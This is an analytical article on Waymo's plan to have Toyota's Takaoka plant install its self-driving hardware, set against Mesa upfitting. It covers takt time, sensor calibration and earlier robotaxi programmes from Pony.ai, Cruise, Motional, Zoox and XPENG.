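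Hyundai therefore does some of the hardest work, fitting the backup systems and the automatic doors. Workers in Arizona then have to add the sensors, the computer and whatever wiring and cleaning equipment is still missing. The companies haven't said which of them installs the wiring harness. If Hyundai lays the cables while the car is still open, the work in Arizona may be mostly mounting units and plugging them in.

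Factory integration at Takaoka looks like a large change from how the I-Pace was fitted out, but it is a smaller change from the Ioniq 5, because Hyundai's plant already builds a car specifically for the Waymo Driver. Toyota would also install the Driver, so the cars would no longer have to travel between two sites.

The Ioniq 5 is also too new to show how well this division of work performs. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, has given two dates for the start of deliveries. On 1 October 2026, the first day of the quarter, he said that Hyundai had begun delivering cars to Waymo "this quarter" (Choi, 2026, *호세 무뇨스 현대차 "웨이모에 로보택시 인도 시작⋯자율주행 선구자 될 것"*). On 17 November he said that supply would start in December (Kim, 2026, *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도”*). Hyundai may have handed over a few cars in October, or Muñoz may have been describing the plan for the quarter, since the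 company had already told investors to expect deliveries then. December is the safer date for regular supply.

Muñoz added that Hyundai would export some of the cars and that the volume would be considerable. S&P Global's *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028* describes a much larger order than the Mesa plant has ever handled. The plant has averaged eight or nine cars a day and would have to grow many times over to equip them, even with Hyundai doing the hardest part of the work.

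### Why upfitting has suited Waymo

Upfitting has let Waymo change carmakers without starting again. When it announced the Toyota talks, Waymo said it was aiming for a "generalizable driver" for many kinds of vehicle (Waymo, 2025). A separate plant suits that aim because its workers can equip a Jaguar, a Zeekr and a Hyundai in the same building. Each model needs its own brackets and instructions, but the computer, the test equipment and much of the staff's experience carry over. When Jaguar dropped the I-Pace, Waymo could keep adding robotaxis from the cars it had in stock while it prepared the Ojai. If American restrictions on Chinese vehicles tighten further, Waymo will still have the Ioniq 5 from Georgia.

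This freedom is limited because Waymo still depends on the carmaker for the control interface and the backup systems. In practice, it can choose only among the few companies willing to do that work.

A separate site also makes it easier to change the hardware, which matters a lot because Waymo is still redesigning its sensors and has just introduced its own chip. Waymo moved from the fifth generation to the sixth while it was still equipping I-Paces with the older system in Mesa. Zeekr could keep building base vehicles in the meantime, and a late sensor or faulty bracket in Arizona would not have stopped its line in Ningbo. A carmaker that installs the same part on its main line risks delaying every car behind it, including those for private customers.

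A plant of Mesa's size can also reasonably take on a few hundred Ojais, which would be a nuisance on a line that builds hundreds of cars a day. If demand is weak or Waymo finds a fault in its own hardware, it can hold back finished base vehicles, though this ties up money in parked cars.

Finally, Waymo keeps closer control of its technology. It designs and assembles the Waymo Driver in the United States, and its own staff at the plant can spot installation faults early and correct the design. Waymo also has commercial reasons to protect its technology, because its suppliers may become competitors. Hyundai owns a self-driving company, Motional, and Toyota is developing a system for its own cars. Using an upfitting plant means that neither carmaker needs to handle Waymo's sensors or learn how Waymo calibrates them.

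That control was never complete, since Magna's workers install the hardware at Mesa and Magna also works for other carmakers. Waymo evidently relies on a contract to protect its designs there. It could make a similar arrangement with Toyota, or send Takaoka sealed units that Toyota's workers only have to mount and connect.

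## What changes when the car plant installs the hardware?

Installing the hardware at Takaoka would spare Waymo from taking finished cars apart and moving them between two sites. Someone would still have to calibrate and commission every car. Waymo's parts would also have to fit into the routine of a plant that Toyota built to produce many similar cars at a steady pace.

### The Takaoka plant

Toyota opened Takaoka in September 1966 to build the Corolla. It had bought about 1.25 million square metres of hilly land for the plant, according to Toyota's *Plant Construction and Expansion*. That is more than 50 times the floor area of the Mesa building. The first target was 20,000 cars a month. Toyota had planned only 5,000 a month when it opened its Motomachi plant in 1959, according to *Takaoka, the Plant That Produced Some of Toyota's Best-Loved Models* (2025) in the company's online magazine,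 Toyota Times.

Takaoka built nearly 800,000 cars in 1980, when it had three lines. It had two by the end of 2007, and output fell below 200,000 a year after Toyota stopped one of them in 2010. Toyota restarted that line in 2013, and output recovered to nearly 400,000, the latest annual total that Toyota Times gives for the plant.

In August 2025 Toyota converted Line 1 at Takaoka into its first line in Japan that builds only battery-electric cars, and moved the Corolla to other plants. Toyota Times' *A Workplace for All* (2025) reported in December that Line 1 was building only the revised bZ4X, so assembly of the model there began between August and December. Line 2 still builds the RAV4 and the Harrier. By May 2026, Toyota's *Production Sites* (2026) also listed the C-HR+, another electric crossover, at Takaoka. Toyota also builds the bZ4X at Motomachi, but chose Takaoka, the plant with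 the dedicated electric line, for the robotaxi.

Line 1 can build an estimated 100,000 cars a year, according to Latam Mobility's *Toyota Opens Exclusive Electric Vehicle Production Line in Japan*, though the figure isn't Toyota's. The sales target for the bZ4X in Japan is 1,700 a month, or about 20,000 a year. Toyota's *新型bZ4X* shows that customers ordered more than 14,000 in under four months after sales opened in October 2025. Exports and the C-HR+ also take up space on the line, but a few hundred robotaxis would be well under 1% of its estimated capacity.

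### Where the parts could go in

Toyota has not published the assembly sequence for the robotaxi. The table below is a reconstruction based on the usual order of work in a car plant and where each part sits in the car.

| Stage | What happens to every car | What the plant could add for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Stamping and welding | Presses form steel panels and robots weld them into a body shell | Roof reinforcement, mounting points and cable holes |
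| Paint | The shell goes through coating baths and ovens | Nothing except plugs to keep paint out of screw threads |
| Trim | Workers lay cables, carpet and roof lining | Larger wiring harness, cleaning hoses, coolant pipes and door motors |
| Chassis | Battery, motors, suspension, brakes and steering join the body | Backup steering, braking and power |
| Final assembly | Workers add bumpers, seats, wheels and fluids | Computer, roof unit and body sensors |
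| Inspection | Inspectors check the finished car | Calibration, leak tests and software |

Holes and mounting points are best made before painting, so that the paint covers their edges. Drilling into a painted roof exposes bare steel, which then needs protection from rust. The sensors have to be installed after the car leaves the paint ovens, because the heat would probably ruin a camera. Takaoka dries the coating on its battery cases at around 150 to 190°C, and body paint needs similar heat.

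The wiring harness benefits most from being installed at the trim stage. A worker there can install a robotaxi harness instead of the standard one, so the only extra time is the difference between the two installation times, whereas an upfitter has to lay a second set of cables beside the first. Many car plants also take the doors off after painting and complete them on a separate line, which would be a convenient place to add the motors.

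The plant would need to deliver the right harness to the right car. Toyota already has a system at Takaoka that sorts parts by type and by the production stage where they are used. Line workers walked as much as 15 km a day to fetch parts before the system was introduced and now walk about 2.7 km, according to Toyota Times. The system could presumably treat the robotaxi's parts as one more variant, much as a plant handles cars with two- and four-wheel drive.

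At the end of a Toyota line, inspectors make a 1,500-point check and use a handheld device to confirm that each car has the correct parts (Toyota's virtual factory tour shows both steps). These checks would be especially useful for a robotaxi whose hidden parts differ from those of the private car behind it on the line. If a worker fitted the wrong harness and no one noticed until the roof lining was in place, workers would have to take the car apart, which factory integration should avoid.

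### What disappears and what stays

The clearest saving is not having to remove and refit trim. An upfitter also often needs adapter brackets to attach equipment to panels that the carmaker designed for something else. If Toyota welds suitable mounting points into the shell, most of those brackets become unnecessary. The plant can also fit the robotaxi's own bumpers from the start, whereas an upfitter may have to take off a new standard bumper and then modify, store or scrap it.

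Installing the hardware at the car plant also eliminates the trip from the carmaker to the upfitting site, along with the loading, unloading and damage checks at each end. This could save two ocean crossings for a car that will work in Japan, since upfitting it in Mesa would mean shipping it to Arizona and back. A car for London still has to travel from Japan to Britain, but it can go directly.

Installing the hardware at Takaoka could also avoid repeated calibration of the car's standard sensors. According to S&P Global's guidance for repair shops, mechanics have to recalibrate a driver-assistance radar after removing the bumper in front of it. If the base vehicle arrives with Toyota's radar already calibrated, an upfitter who takes off the front bumper has to repeat that work. Takaoka could calibrate the radar once, after installing all the hardware. This only applies if the robotaxi keeps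 Toyota's standard sensors, and the companies have not said whether it will.

Much of the job stays the same. The car needs the same cameras, lidars, radars and computer, and it still needs calibration and commissioning. Waymo will probably want its own final check even if Toyota's inspectors have approved the car. iMagazine argued that Waymo will gain Japanese repeatability and factory quality control. That is plausible for the cables and brackets, but the sensors still need individual attention because of their geometry.

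### Takt time, or why six hours is a long time

A car plant can't add a few hours of work to one car in the middle of a line without making every car behind it wait. Each workstation has to finish its share of the work within the takt time, the interval at which finished cars leave the line. Vorne, a maker of factory monitoring equipment, quotes a passage in which Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind much of Toyota's production system, defines takt time as the working time available in a day divided by the number of products required.

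Suppose a robotaxi needs six extra hours of labour. This is an assumed figure, since neither company has published one. On a line that releases a car every 60 seconds, each worker has one minute per car:

- **Extra work:** 6 hours × 60 = 360 minutes
- **Extra work slots:** 360 minutes ÷ 1 minute = 360 per car
- **Extra stations with four workers at each:** 360 ÷ 4 = 90
- **Extra line length at 6 metres per station:** 90 × 6 = 540 metres

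Line 1 is probably slower than that. If it builds 100,000 cars a year over 250 days, with two shifts of 7.5 hours, it has 54,000 seconds a day to make 400 cars. The takt time is then 135 seconds, and the same six hours of work would fill 160 slots, or 40 stations with four workers each.

Forty stations might be acceptable if every car were a robotaxi. If only one car in a hundred is, the 160 people at those stations would have nothing to do for the other 99. Toyota could give them other work between robotaxis, or spread the robotaxis out so that a mobile team can follow each one down the line, but both become awkward when each robotaxi needs this much extra work.

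Installing the hardware in a side area avoids the problem. If the tasks divide evenly, four workers could finish the six hours of labour in an hour and a half and equip five cars in a 7.5-hour shift. A fleet of 100 would take them 20 working days. Equipping 10,000 robotaxis a year would take eight such teams on a single shift, which would fill a fair-sized workshop but only a small part of a plant like Takaoka.

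Labour hours alone therefore give Toyota little reason to put everything on the main line. Access is a better reason to use the line, which should take the jobs that are much easier while the car is still open, especially those in which a robotaxi part replaces a standard one. These jobs are fitting the reinforced roof, harness, hoses and backup brakes. The roof unit, the computer and most of the sensors can be fitted in the side area, because a worker can reach their mounts without taking anything apart.

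This split would also protect the installation from changes in the pace of the line. Toyota typically reviews takt time every month and makes smaller adjustments every ten days, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Takt Time*. When takt time changes, planners have to redistribute work among the stations. They could leave the side area alone as long as it kept up with the number of robotaxis.

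Takaoka has a precedent in the first Prius, which it began building in December 1997. The hybrid system required special equipment at every stage from stamping to assembly, so Toyota set up a temporary low-volume line. Toyota Times reports that Toyota chose Takaoka partly because its popular models would keep the plant busy if the Prius sold badly. The same reasoning suits robotaxis, whose numbers are hard to predict. The Prius was harder to introduce, though, because it was an entirely new car, while the robotaxi shares most of its parts with a bZ4X that the plant already makes.

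Toyota is also developing assembly lines without conveyors, on which unfinished cars move under their own power at very low speed. It expects these lines to make layouts easier to change and to shorten the preparation for a new model, according to *Changing the plant status quo and the future of manufacturing*. On such a line, a robotaxi could move to a side area and perhaps rejoin later. Toyota tested the technology for its next generation of electric cars and has not announced it for Line 1.

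### Why every sensor needs calibration

Calibration gives the software six numbers for each sensor, three for its position on the car and three for the angles at which it points. The sixth-generation Waymo Driver has 23 cameras, lidars and radars in total, so a complete set contains 138 numbers, not counting the internal properties of each lens or laser.

The angles matter most, because the sideways error they cause grows with distance:

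**sideways error = distance × tan(angle error)**

For one degree at 100 metres, this gives 100 × 0.01746, or about 1.75 metres. That is roughly half the width of a traffic lane, enough to make a parked car seem to block the road.

| Angle error | At 30 m | At 100 m | At 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 5 cm | 17 cm | 87 cm |
| 0.5° | 26 cm | 87 cm | 4.4 m |
| 1° | 52 cm | 1.75 m | 8.7 m |

An error in position is much less serious. If the software records a camera's position as 3 millimetres too far to the left, everything the camera sees will be 3 millimetres out, whether it is across the street or half a kilometre away.

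Mounts fix a sensor's position better than its angle. *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2025) reports that installers typically place sensors to within millimetres but often get the rotation wrong by a degree or more. The team works for Inceptio Technology, a Chinese self-driving company, and designed its calibration method for factories and repair shops.

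Better brackets alone can't solve this. If a bracket 10 centimetres wide is off by 0.1 degrees, one edge sits only 0.17 millimetres too far forward. A layer of paint or a slightly uneven weld could cause that. Toyota's welding robots may place the mounts more consistently than people with hand tools, but the plant would still have to measure the result on each car.

### Calibration at the end of the line

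The usual calibration method uses targets of known shape and size. Each sensor observes the same target, and the software searches for the sensor positions and angles that make all the observations agree. A checkerboard works well for cameras, and a metal reflector gives radar a strong echo.

Li and colleagues used square foam boards, 60 centimetres wide, with a printed pattern for the camera to detect and a flat surface for the lidar. The software tried a range of possible rotations to find a rough match, then refined it. In a test with deliberate errors of up to 10 degrees around each axis, all 100 runs with the rough search succeeded, compared with only 6 of 100 without it. A sensor that a worker has mounted slightly crooked is therefore not a major problem if the station measures its angle properly.

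Time is a bigger difficulty. Li and colleagues argue that a factory can typically allow only a few seconds for the whole procedure. In their experiments, the vehicle moved back and forth between 6 and 30 metres from the boards for about 20 seconds, and the computer took another 25 seconds to process 200 pairs of images and lidar scans. Those 45 seconds would fit within Line 1's estimated takt time, but they covered only one camera and one lidar, and a Waymo car has many more sensors, facing in every direction. The station could process their data in parallel or use fewer images, but it would still need targets all around the car.

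It would also need space. *Automatic LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration System using Photodetector and Planar Board* (You, Oh and colleagues, 2020) notes that inspection areas in car plants are often only a few metres long and contain other machinery. The team placed a single board 2.5 metres from a lidar. At that distance, the beams of their fairly coarse sensor landed almost 9 centimetres apart vertically, and the edge of the board could easily fall between two of them, so they built light detectors into the board to register where the beams hit. The system measured the lidar's angle to within 0.1 degrees and its position to within 3 millimetres.

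That is impressive for such a small space, but even 0.1 degrees matters at long range. Results can be considerably worse in short rooms with ordinary targets. When Li and colleagues used only data from within 8.5 metres, the left-right angle varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.22 degrees, or 1.9 metres at the limit of Waymo's range. The standard deviation rose to 0.37 degrees when they used only boards more than 25 metres away, because fewer laser points landed on them. A station with targets at several distances should do better than one with only near or only far targets.

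The car also has to be aligned correctly when its sensors are calibrated. If its rear wheels are 5 millimetres out of line with its front wheels, the car sits about 0.1 degrees askew, and a station that didn't correct for this would add the same error to every sensor's calibration. S&P Global lists wheel alignment, ride height and tyre size among the changes that call for recalibration. Toyota would therefore have to finish the suspension and wheels before the main calibration, which would come at the very end of the process no matter where the sensors were installed.

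In the patent application *Systems and Methods for Vehicle Sensor Calibration in a Vehicle Assembly Environment*, Ford engineers Kothari, Murphy and colleagues (2026) write that existing stations at the end of car production lines cannot calibrate all the sensors a Level 3 car needs, so more calibration follows after the car leaves the plant. They propose a lane that the car drives along between double-sided targets. In one version, each target has cut-outs for lidar, 16 printed tags for cameras and a reflector for radar. The application gives no test results for this design, but the calibration problem applies at least as much to a Level 4 car.

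Another approach is to calibrate the sensors on the road, without targets. *UniCal* (2024), from researchers at the self-driving company Waabi, describes a "drive-and-calibrate" method that compares what the sensors record as the car moves through ordinary surroundings. Toyota could then do without a large calibration hall. Including radar makes this calibration harder because radar data are sparse and noisy (*Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization*, 2026). Calibrating on the road also takes longer than at a fixed station and depends more on traffic and weather.

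Waymo has not described its own calibration method. Since its cars in Phoenix can pick up passengers within half an hour of leaving Mesa, it must do nearly all the calibration before they leave. The simplest plan for Takaoka would be to copy Mesa's equipment and put it in or beside the side area, where a car can stay longer than 135 seconds.

### Drawbacks and possible answers

Installing the hardware at the factory makes the design harder to change. If a camera's mount is part of a welded body, Toyota may have to alter tools and test the new shell before Waymo can move the camera. The companies could ease this by agreeing on fixed mounting points and connectors, so that Waymo can change what is inside the roof unit without changing the roof. They could also include a few spare cables in the harness. A future generation with sensors in quite different places would still require new bodywork,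 which is probably the most lasting drawback of the arrangement.

Waymo's hardware also has to reach Japan from the United States, since Waymo has not announced production anywhere else. Sensors and computers take up far less room than cars, so they are much easier to ship than bZ4Xs bound for Arizona. The shipping time is a bigger concern, because a fault that workers discover in the first set might be present in every set still in transit. If Takaoka equipped 20 cars a day and the parts spent four weeks at sea, that would be 400 sets. Waymo could send early batches by air while the design is still changing, and move some assembly to Japan if volumes justify it.

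A late part could disrupt more production at Takaoka than at Mesa. Under Toyota's just-in-time system, suppliers deliver parts shortly before workers need them, and the line holds only a small stock. Toyota counts more than 30,000 parts in a car, and Waymo's would be among the least familiar. If a missing harness stopped Line 1 for 30 minutes, Toyota would build about 13 fewer cars at the estimated takt time, nearly all of them for private customers. Toyota could keep a larger stock of Waymo's parts than usual, or leave a robotaxi out of the sequence until its parts arrive. If workers installed the roof unit in a side area, a missing unit wouldn't stop the line, because the car could wait there.

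New production processes also tend to have problems at first. Toyota rebuilt Line 1 in 2007 with the latest equipment and roughly doubled its speed, but a manager who worked on it recalled "many problems" early on. Starting with a few test cars would give Toyota and Waymo time to find such problems before they affected many vehicles.

Responsibility for defects is harder to settle in advance. If a camera gives poor readings after six months, the cause could be Waymo's sensor, Toyota's bracket, a badly seated plug or the calibration. Toyota and Waymo's announcement doesn't mention warranties or liability. Responsibility can also be unclear with upfitting, where the carmaker hands over a finished car and the upfitter answers for the rest. If the upfitter opens that car, a later water leak might come from the original seal or from how it was refitted. With one plant and one set of records, the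 companies could trace a fault more easily, but they would still need a contract that states who pays for a recall.

Toyota, a possible competitor, would also see more of Waymo's technology than a supplier of base vehicles does. Sealed units would hide the sensors and the computer, but calibration could reveal how Waymo combines the sensors' data. Waymo could run the calibration software on the car's own computer and show Toyota's workers only whether the car had passed, or it could keep its own staff at the station. Takaoka's battery factory handles sensitive information, and Toyota normally keeps its interior closed to the public. Waymo would need restrictions that also protect its secrets from Toyota.

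## What happened when other carmakers built robotaxis in their plants?

General Motors installed self-driving hardware in one of its own car plants as early as 2017, and Toyota has been building robotaxis in China since February 2026. The plants in these and later cases managed to build the cars, but most programmes stayed small, usually because the cars weren't ready to drive without a person or the company lacked permission to run them.

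### Toyota's other bZ4X robotaxi

The closest case to Takaoka is a robotaxi also based on the bZ4X. Pony.ai, a Chinese self-driving company, developed it with Toyota's Chinese subsidiary and GAC Toyota, an equal joint venture between Toyota and the Chinese group GAC. The first production car left GAC Toyota's fifth production line in February 2026, and the model began carrying the public in Guangzhou on 16 November, as Monika (2026) reported in *Pony.ai, Toyota launch public L4 service...*.

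With the Guangzhou car, Toyota has already turned a bZ4X into a Level 4 car and put it into production, so Takaoka is less of a first for the company than the October announcement might suggest. Toyota's Chinese subsidiary describes the Guangzhou car as Toyota's first mass-produced electric robotaxi, according to East Money's *丰田与小马智行合作车型铂智4X Robotaxi在广州开启示范运营* (2026). Takaoka will use a different driving system.

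Pony.ai and Toyota were slow to move from converting cars to producing robotaxis. They began working together in 2019 and first converted Lexus cars and Sienna minivans. In August 2023 they announced a joint venture with GAC Toyota, with an investment of RMB 1 billion (about $139 million at the time). TechNode (2023) noted that the partners gave no number of cars and no date for mass production. The first production car came two and a half years after the announcement, and the first public rides more than three years after it.

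The partners planned for Level 4 driving from the start of the bZ4X project, according to Chen (2026), *小马智行与丰田量产Robotaxi广州接单 L4自动驾驶加速运营落地*. Pony.ai based requirements for the vehicle on its experience of running robotaxis, and Toyota worked on the backup systems, reliability and cabin. Under the 2023 agreement, GAC Toyota would supply electric cars with Toyota's redundant systems already built in, and Pony.ai would provide the driving technology (Brook-Jones, 2023).

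Toyota now has a bZ4X with a redundant control system designed for Level 4, and it could probably reuse much of that design for the Waymo cars at Takaoka. That could help a good deal, because backup steering and braking are among the hardest things to add to a finished car. Neither company has said that Toyota will reuse the design, and the Chinese bZ4X may use parts from local suppliers that Takaoka doesn't buy from.

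### Where GAC Toyota's plant installs the hardware

Accounts of the Guangzhou plant leave open some of the same questions as the Takaoka announcement. Pony.ai's *Pony.ai and Toyota Advance Robotaxi Commercialization with Mass-Produced bZ4X Robotaxis* (2026) describes production as a joint effort by Pony.ai and GAC Toyota. Monika names the fifth production line, while Gasgoo's *Pony.ai, Toyota's Mass-Produced Robotaxi Rollout Marks Dawn of Large-Scale Commercialization* describes a dedicated robotaxi line with its own production management, quality control and safety management.

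Both descriptions would be true if the base vehicle were built on the fifth line and then moved to a smaller line to have Pony.ai's equipment installed. That would resemble the side area that seems most practical for Takaoka, but the companies haven't confirmed that they build the car this way. They have said only that they designed it for factory production and don't convert it after assembly.

Pony.ai's seventh-generation system is at least as demanding to install as the Waymo Driver. It has nine lidars and 14 cameras, along with other sensors, according to Huanqiu's *小马智行发布第七代自动驾驶系统 三款Robotaxi车型启动量产测试* (2025). The current Waymo Driver has four lidars and 13 cameras. If a Toyota joint venture can fit and calibrate Pony.ai's larger set in series production, the number of sensors is unlikely to prevent Takaoka from installing the Waymo Driver.

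Pony.ai takes part in the production itself in Guangzhou, which shows that Toyota is at least willing to share a production line with a self-driving company. But Toyota and Waymo have not said whether Waymo's staff will work at Takaoka.

### How many of the thousand cars exist?

The partners have had the same target for more than two years. In April 2024 they were planning a first phase of 1,000 cars, according to Smart Auto Club, a small website about cars. When the first production car appeared in February 2026, Pony.ai said that more than 1,000 would follow that year. Monika's *First mass-produced Bozhi 4X Robotaxi rolls off line* gives the number as "thousands" (Bozhi 4X is the car's Chinese name), but this is probably a translation error, since the other accounts all give about 1,000.

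Pony.ai has not published a count of the bZ4Xs it has received. It does publish the size of its whole fleet, which also includes robotaxis based on cars from GAC and another Chinese carmaker, BAIC:

- **23 November 2025:** 961, of which 667 had the seventh-generation system (Pandaily's *Pony.ai Q3 2025* (2025))
- **April 2026:** more than 1,400 (Pony.ai's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026))
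- **30 June 2026:** 1,975 (AutoTechInsight's report on Pony.ai's second-quarter results (2026))
- **30 September 2026:** 2,768, with a target of 3,500 by the end of the year (Pony.ai's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026))

The fleet grew by 793 cars in the third quarter, or about 264 a month. That is 1.5 times the estimated rate at which Waymo's Mesa plant equipped I-Paces. At that pace, the fleet would reach its year-end target, which requires another 732 cars in three months.

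It's hard to tell how much of this growth came from Toyota. The roughly 1,800 cars added to the fleet between November 2025 and September 2026 could include 1,000 bZ4Xs, but the GAC and BAIC models could also account for most of the increase. Pony.ai already had 667 seventh-generation cars in November 2025, so its expansion began before the first production bZ4X was built.

The new cars also took a long time to reach passengers. Pony.ai had a permit to test the bZ4X on Guangzhou's roads by late April, and public service began 280 days after the first production car left the line. If Takaoka finished its first robotaxi on 1 January 2027 and Waymo needed the same time, public rides would begin in early October. Waymo's validation could well take more or less time, and Japan has its own approval process, but installing the hardware in the plant does little to shorten the wait between production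 and public service.

Pony.ai called the November launch a "fully driverless commercial" service in the title of *Pony.ai and Toyota Launch Fully Driverless Commercial Services with Gen-7 bZ4X Robotaxi* (2026), but Toyota's Chinese subsidiary called it a demonstration operation, starting in Guangzhou's Nansha district. Chen points out that demonstration service with a production model is not the same as large-scale commercial use, which will depend on maintenance costs and the cars' reliability.

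### The 70% cut in parts cost

Pony.ai says that the parts for its seventh-generation driving system cost 70% less than those for the sixth. Toyota's plant can't explain the reduction, because China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025) reported the same percentage in April 2025, about ten months before the first production bZ4X. The reduction applies to the system in all three models, whoever builds the car.

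The figure also refers to the bill of materials, the total cost of the parts in a product. It leaves out the labour of installing them and, in this case, the base vehicle. Most of the reduction probably came from cheaper sensors and computing hardware, so the figure doesn't show what a company saves by moving installation into a car plant.

In April 2026, Pony.ai forecast that its 2027 robotaxi for the Chinese market would cost less than RMB 230,000, including the base vehicle and the driving system. That is about $34,000 at the exchange rate implied by its third-quarter results. The company did not say which model it meant, and no separate figure for the bZ4X is public.

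The joint venture's budget of RMB 1 billion gives a rough idea of the fixed cost. Spread over the first 1,000 cars, it comes to RMB 1 million each, more than four times the forecast price of a whole robotaxi. Over 10,000 cars, it would be RMB 100,000 each. These figures overstate the cost of production alone, because the budget also covers development and operations. But a project of this kind needs many more than 1,000 cars to recover the partners' spending.

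### General Motors and Cruise

General Motors (GM) tried factory integration almost a decade before Toyota. It bought Cruise, a self-driving company in San Francisco, in 2016. By June 2017, GM's Orion plant in Michigan had built 130 electric Chevrolet Bolts with self-driving hardware. The plant also built ordinary Bolts, and GM said it was the first company to assemble self-driving test cars in a mass-production plant.

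The following year GM announced that it would invest more than $100 million in Orion and a second Michigan plant, Brownstown, to make a production version. Brownstown would assemble the roof units and Orion would build the cars. GM chose to assemble the most complicated sensor unit away from the main line even though it also owned the self-driving company.

Production capacity did not hold Cruise back. Its co-founder Kyle Vogt said in 2017 that the cars came from a plant able to build hundreds of thousands of vehicles a year. Cruise planned to open a public service in 2019 but postponed it that July because the cars needed more testing. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco only in 2022. Its software recall in November 2023 covered 950 cars.

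The recall followed an accident on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. The software had misjudged the collision and the managers had misled the regulators, but the Orion plant had no part in either failure.

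Manufacturing played a somewhat larger role in the fate of the Origin, which GM and Cruise had intended as the Bolt's successor. They unveiled it in January 2020 as a box-shaped van with no steering wheel or pedals, and GM planned to build it at its Factory Zero plant in Detroit. American safety rules are written for cars with these controls, so the Origin needed a federal exemption, and a manufacturer could sell at most 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. GM paused production in November 2023 after a small pre-commercial run.

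GM gave up on the Origin robotaxi in July 2024. It blamed regulatory uncertainty about the design and said a next-generation Bolt would cost less per vehicle. This supports the Takaoka plan, since the bZ4X is also an adapted production car and doesn't need a new body.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. A better factory would not have restored Cruise's permits, and it would have reduced that spending only slightly.

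### Motional, Zoox and XPENG

In November 2023, Hyundai and Motional, its American self-driving company, announced that Hyundai's new plant in Singapore would build a robotaxi version of the Ioniq 5. The plant assembles cars in separate cells instead of along one conveyor, so a car that needs extra hours of work doesn't hold up the others. Motional planned to put the cars into service in the United States starting in 2024.

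In May 2024, Motional suspended its commercial operations, cut its staff and postponed its driverless service to 2026. One of its main backers had decided to stop funding it, and its driving technology needed more work. In January 2026, Motional set a new target of starting driverless rides in Las Vegas by the end of the year. A well-suited plant had been available throughout. Hyundai reportedly received a much larger robotaxi order from Waymo, which relies on upfitting.

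Amazon's Zoox has gone furthest in building factory capacity ahead of its robotaxi service. In June 2025 it opened a plant in Hayward, California, for a vehicle of its own design, which has no steering wheel and has seats that face each other. Zoox said the plant could eventually build 10,000 vehicles a year. When its Las Vegas service opened that September, rides were free because Zoox did not yet have the federal approval needed to charge for them. By late 2025 it had about 50 robotaxis, or 0.5% of the plant's eventual annual capacity.

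The Chinese carmaker XPENG develops both the car and the driving system, so it doesn't have to divide the work with another company. It received a permit for road tests in January 2026, and its first mass-produced robotaxi later came off the line in Guangzhou, according to IMPO's *XPENG's First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Rolls Off the Production Line*. XPENG should have fewer arguments about who pays for a defect, but it still has to pass the same tests and obtain the same permits as Pony.ai.

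### The cases compared

| Programme | What the car plant did | Volume planned | Volume reached | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai and GAC Toyota, bZ4X | Built the car with backup systems and installed the driving hardware jointly with Pony.ai | 1,000 in 2026 | No separate count published | Public service began nine months after the first car |
| GM and Cruise, Bolt | Built the car and installed the hardware | Plant able to build hundreds of thousands a year | 950 cars in the 2023 recall | Software, loss of permits, then funding |
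| GM and Cruise, Origin | Built a purpose-designed vehicle | Up to 2,500 a year under an exemption | Small pre-commercial run | Regulation and cost per vehicle |
| Hyundai and Motional, Ioniq 5 | Robotaxi assembly in Singapore | US service from 2024 | Driverless launch postponed to 2026 | Software and funding |
| Zoox | Built its own vehicle | 10,000 a year at full capacity | About 50 by late 2025 | Federal approval and a gradual start |
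| XPENG | Built the car with the company's own driving system | None established | First production car in 2026 | Too early to judge |

The planned volumes aren't strictly comparable. Some are orders or targets, while others, such as GM's and Zoox's, are the number of robotaxis a plant could build, regardless of how many had been ordered.

### Did the factories produce the volume?

Limited plant capacity doesn't clearly explain why any of these programmes stayed small. GM and Zoox had far more capacity than they used, and Motional already had a plant to build its cars when it delayed its service. Waymo had upfitted nearly 3,900 cars before its June 2026 recall, more than Pony.ai's entire fleet three months later. Factory integration has evidently not been necessary to reach a few thousand cars.

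Pony.ai has grown partly because its cheaper driving system made each car easier to afford. Its seventh-generation cars also averaged 23 orders a day in Guangzhou in late 2025, which gave it a reason to add more. A permit it received in April 2026 let it expand into more of central Guangzhou, where it has since joined two service areas into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres.

Pony.ai asks partners to pay for some of the cars and share in the revenue, and Toyota was the first to agree. The terms of the Waymo deal are still secret, but this precedent shows that Toyota is willing to do more than sell robotaxis to a self-driving company.

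Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) lists four things that Pony.ai and its rivals compete for: city permits, dense demand, carmakers' production capacity and outside capital. A company that has production capacity still needs the other three. Pony.ai as a whole is still losing money. According to the article, its cars now cover their own costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but that calculation leaves out research at headquarters and the expense of opening new cities.

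These cases are weaker evidence about what a factory can do once the other problems are solved, because Cruise and Motional ran into trouble before they needed thousands of cars. Waymo already has driverless cars in 15 cities and a fleet several times the size of Cruise's, so it is more likely than either company was to reach the point where the supply of equipped cars limits its growth.

The Guangzhou line will probably give the first real evidence on this, before Takaoka has built many cars. If Pony.ai reports in early 2027 that about 1,000 bZ4Xs are carrying passengers, Toyota will have shown that it can equip robotaxis in series. The average rate would be only about 90 a month, roughly half the estimated rate at Mesa. A much lower number would be harder to interpret unless Pony.ai also said how many finished cars were waiting for permits.

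## How much money could this save per car?

Neither Toyota nor Waymo has published a figure for the saving per bZ4X robotaxi. Assumed figures for labour, parts and shipping suggest roughly $2,000 to $5,000 per car, before Toyota pays for any changes to the plant. That is a small part of what a robotaxi costs, and the plant changes could easily cost more than the total saving on only a few hundred cars.

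Waymo has claimed a cost advantage for upfitting. When it announced the Mesa plant, its vice president of operations, Ryan McNamara, said the site "enables the cost efficiency" that the company needed to grow (Waymo, 2025). Waymo has made no such claim for Takaoka.

### Who says it will be cheaper?

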